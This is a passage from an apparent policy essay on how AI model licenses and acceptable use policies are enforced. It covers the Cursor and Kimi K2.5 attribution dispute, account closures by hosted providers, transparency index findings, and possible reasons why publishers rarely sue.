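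Henderson and Lemley also cite reports of criminal prosecutions over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but that conduct is a crime whatever the model's license allows.

Public authorities can't enforce every restriction in place of licensors, though. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found 127 distinct kinds of forbidden use in the policies of 30 developers. More than 40 of them concern content that may be illegal, such as fraud, defamation and malware. For these, a prosecutor, a regulator or a victim may have a claim that doesn't depend on the license.

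The other two thirds include many lawful activities. Nine of the 30 policies forbid political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, and four forbid content that promotes eating disorders. If a campaign manager downloaded a model under a policy that forbids political uses and wrote leaflets with it, only the licensor would have grounds to object. These restrictions add the most to existing law, but the search found no publisher that had enforced one against someone running downloaded weights.

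### Cursor and the credit for Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. After users spotted references to Kimi in it and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base model, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

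Kimi K2.5 has an MIT license with an added condition that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5", according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. Moonshot employees tested the tokenizer of Cursor's Composer 2 and found it identical to Kimi's. They then asked one of Cursor's founders on social media about license compliance and payment.

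An identical tokenizer suggests where a model came from but doesn't prove it, because a developer can reuse a tokenizer with newly trained weights. Cursor's own statement established the model's origin, but not whether Cursor had broken the license. BestHub infers from Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation that the company was over the threshold, but the condition depends on users and revenue, which a valuation doesn't measure. Cursor's share of the training compute doesn't show whether it broke the license either, because the condition, as BestHub describes it, depends on the size of the product.

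This dispute resembles the older open source cases because anyone could see that the name was missing from the product, and the company could fix the problem by adding it. If Cursor had used compliance tools before release, a bill of materials that named Kimi K2.5 as the parent model would have shown its lawyers which license to read. They could still have missed the added condition if they had relied on a scanner that reported only "MIT".

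### Closing accounts on a company's own service

Companies that run their models on their own servers can enforce their terms without going to court. OpenAI, for example, has closed accounts used for covert influence campaigns. Henderson and Lemley cite two of its announcements from 2024, one in May about several such operations and one in August about an Iranian misinformation campaign.

To close an account, a provider needs a reason to look at it, someone to review the conversations, and a contract term that allows it to stop serving the customer. It doesn't have to own a copyright in the weights or prove a financial loss. If the provider closes an account by mistake, the customer loses access and has to complain.

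The group in the earlier example that wrote fake election comments with a downloaded Llama model would have no account to lose. Operators who lose a ChatGPT account can open another or switch to a downloaded model, so a ban mostly makes their work harder. OpenAI's announcements also cover only the campaigns it detected.

Providers can use the same power to enforce commercial terms, and their terms may allow them to cut off competitors as well as fraudsters. *AI Neutrality* (2026) cites a January 2026 news report that Anthropic had cracked down on unauthorized use of its Claude models by rivals and by third-party "harnesses", programs that run a model on a user's behalf. The paper proposes that developers should not be able to discriminate unreasonably among similar users on price, speed or quality.

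#### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Many businesses use open-weight models through a cloud provider, which could in principle close accounts as OpenAI does. But the provider didn't write the model's terms. Klyman points out that Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. Amazon would have to enforce several quite different policies. Anthropic's policy, for example, agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories.

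Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers enforced the developers' policies. A provider could build separate filters for each model, or it could apply the strictest rule in each category to every model, but then customers would lose uses that most developers allow.

Platforms that only distribute models have a similar problem. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and GitHub struggled to enforce even their own policies across thousands of models, each of which may have its own restrictions.

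Chinese rules adopted in July 2023 go further than contracts and require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting functions or ending the service. Klyman notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them.

#### Researchers who lose access

Strict enforcement can also penalize legitimate researchers. Someone who tests whether a model will produce malware has to ask for malware, which looks like a violation. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately in such cases. A high number of closed accounts therefore doesn't prove that enforcement is good unless the company also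 reports how many closures it reversed.

### What developers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders know little about how often companies enforce their policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by Stanford researchers, has asked about this three times:

| Edition | Companies | Disclosure about enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 3 disclosed how they enforce their policy, and 2 gave users any justification |
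| 2024 | 14 | 10 disclosed some high-level details, 8 whether users can appeal, and 7 whether users receive a justification |
| 2025 | 13 | between 6 and 12 disclosed their methods, their statistics or both |

The 2023 figures come from a shorter web article by Klyman with the same title as the paper, and the 2024 figures come from the paper itself. Part of the improvement is due to a change in method. In 2023 the index team searched for public information, while in 2024 companies submitted reports, which could include information they had not disclosed before.

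The 2025 range follows from the scores that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published for each company. They awarded up to five points for acceptable use policies:

- who may use the model
- which uses the policy allows and forbids
- how the company enforces the policy
- statistics on enforcement
- differences between regions

All 13 companies earned the points for users and uses, so each scored at least 40%. Anthropic scored 100%, so it disclosed both its enforcement methods and its statistics. Five companies scored 80%, so they earned two of the remaining three points and must have disclosed something about enforcement. Six companies, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 60%, and their one extra point could be for enforcement or for regional differences.

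Meta scored 40%, so it earned no points for enforcement methods or statistics. The assessment covered Llama 4, whose license and policy contain the many conduct obligations counted earlier. Meta prepared its own report for the index, so the researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a published enforcement process.

A good score also may not apply to people who download weights. DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT license with no use restrictions, so any policy DeepSeek enforces must apply to its hosted service. The index covered each company's main distribution channels and no longer included its earlier questions about justifications and appeals. The 2025 results therefore can't show whether users receive better explanations than they did in 2024.

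Google reported for the 2024 edition that it had taken no enforcement action under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. That alone doesn't show whether nobody had broken the policy, Google hadn't detected any violations, or it had acted under other terms.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a later review of a partly different group of companies, examined more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the 13 providers covered, which include Stability AI, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI. The review rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading organizations and "limited" among the rest.

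Partnership on AI found that providers report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. It also found that practical difficulties reduce reporting on open models. A publisher of downloadable weights would have to collect usage data from companies and individuals who have no duty to supply it.

### Why there are so few cases

The lack of lawsuits has several possible explanations, and they predict different things about when publishers would act.

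The legal basis for these restrictions is weak, and Henderson and Lemley consider this the main reason for the lack of enforcement. They point out that although lawsuits are expensive, some licensors are among the world's largest companies and can afford lawyers. Lawyers might also take the worst cases for free, and courts can sometimes make the loser pay the winner's fees. But a publisher that sued could lose and establish that its terms don't bind anyone.

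This is a good reason for caution, but open source developers faced legal uncertainty too, and Welte sued before judges had settled whether the GPL was enforceable. Legal doubt also doesn't explain why publishers have been so quiet outside court. A public complaint or a letter takes little effort and sets no precedent, as Moonshot's employees showed.

Publishers can rarely monitor how people use downloaded models, which probably explains much of the lack of reported enforcement against private use. It can't explain the lack of reported enforcement against deepfake websites, which had to be visible to attract customers. The San Francisco city attorney found enough evidence to sue the websites' owners, and a model publisher could have looked at the same sites.

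**Publishers have little commercial reason to enforce use restrictions.** A publisher that sued a deepfake site would spend money to protect people who aren't its customers, and would draw attention to what its model can do. By contrast, Moonshot had commercial reasons to question Cursor, as Anthropic did to act against unauthorized use of Claude. Klyman similarly argues in a web article that few people will be paid to enforce the terms of responsible-AI licenses. In open source, Welte and the Software Freedom Conservancy pursued violations as a cause.

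This explanation fits the table best, because the only publisher of downloadable weights that complained did so over credit and payment. But four incidents are a small sample, and journalists may be more likely to report a dispute between well-known companies than a letter to an obscure website.

Publishers can also benefit from restrictions they never enforce. Meta's Llama licenses require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Klyman argues that acceptable use policies shift responsibility, and possibly liability, from developers to users. Publishers can also cite the policies in discussions with governments. When a US agency asked in 2024 whether open models could harm fairness in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta mentioned in its reply that the Llama 2 policy prohibits certain high-risk uses.

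**Publishers may not want every ban enforced.** The Llama 2 policy forbids using the model to operate heavy machinery, and Klyman notes that this could plausibly cover a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Developers often copy each other's lists of banned uses, so nobody may have considered whether a given ban suits a given model. A developer might therefore ignore violations that do more good than harm.

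According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Klyman writes that developers may also negotiate private contracts that allow uses their public policies forbid. An outsider who sees a weapons manufacturer using a model therefore can't be sure that the manufacturer is violating the developer's terms.

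**The restrictions may work without lawsuits.** Klyman, like McDuff and colleagues, expects most companies to comply without being sued, and adds that most individuals have no interest in forbidden uses. If so, the lack of cases is partly because few ordinary businesses violate the restrictions. The deepfake websites fit this explanation, since their owners had built a business on the forbidden use.

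Nobody has measured whether use restrictions change what companies do. A company that rejects a model because of its license leaves no public trace, and neither does one that breaks the license on a private server. Klyman suggests collecting surveys and donated chat logs from users, which could show how hosted services enforce their policies. Researchers could also survey companies about whether a use restriction has ever changed a product or led them to choose another model.

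The number of restrictions in a policy is a poor measure of how seriously its author takes them. In Klyman's sample, developers of open-weight models listed 24.5 forbidden uses on average, compared with 20 for closed developers. One possible reason is that a developer has less to lose by banning a use when it can't enforce the ban. Klyman also mentions the standard lists in responsible-AI licenses and the exclusion of open developers that have no policy. The difference is small compared with the variation within each group, so it is weak evidence for any of these reasons.

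There may also have been no lawsuits partly because these licenses are new. Version 2 of the GPL appeared in 1991, and a court first enforced the GPL in 2004. BigScience published its first responsible-AI license in 2022. Four years without a lawsuit is short by comparison, although the GPL's requirements were easier to check and had better legal support.
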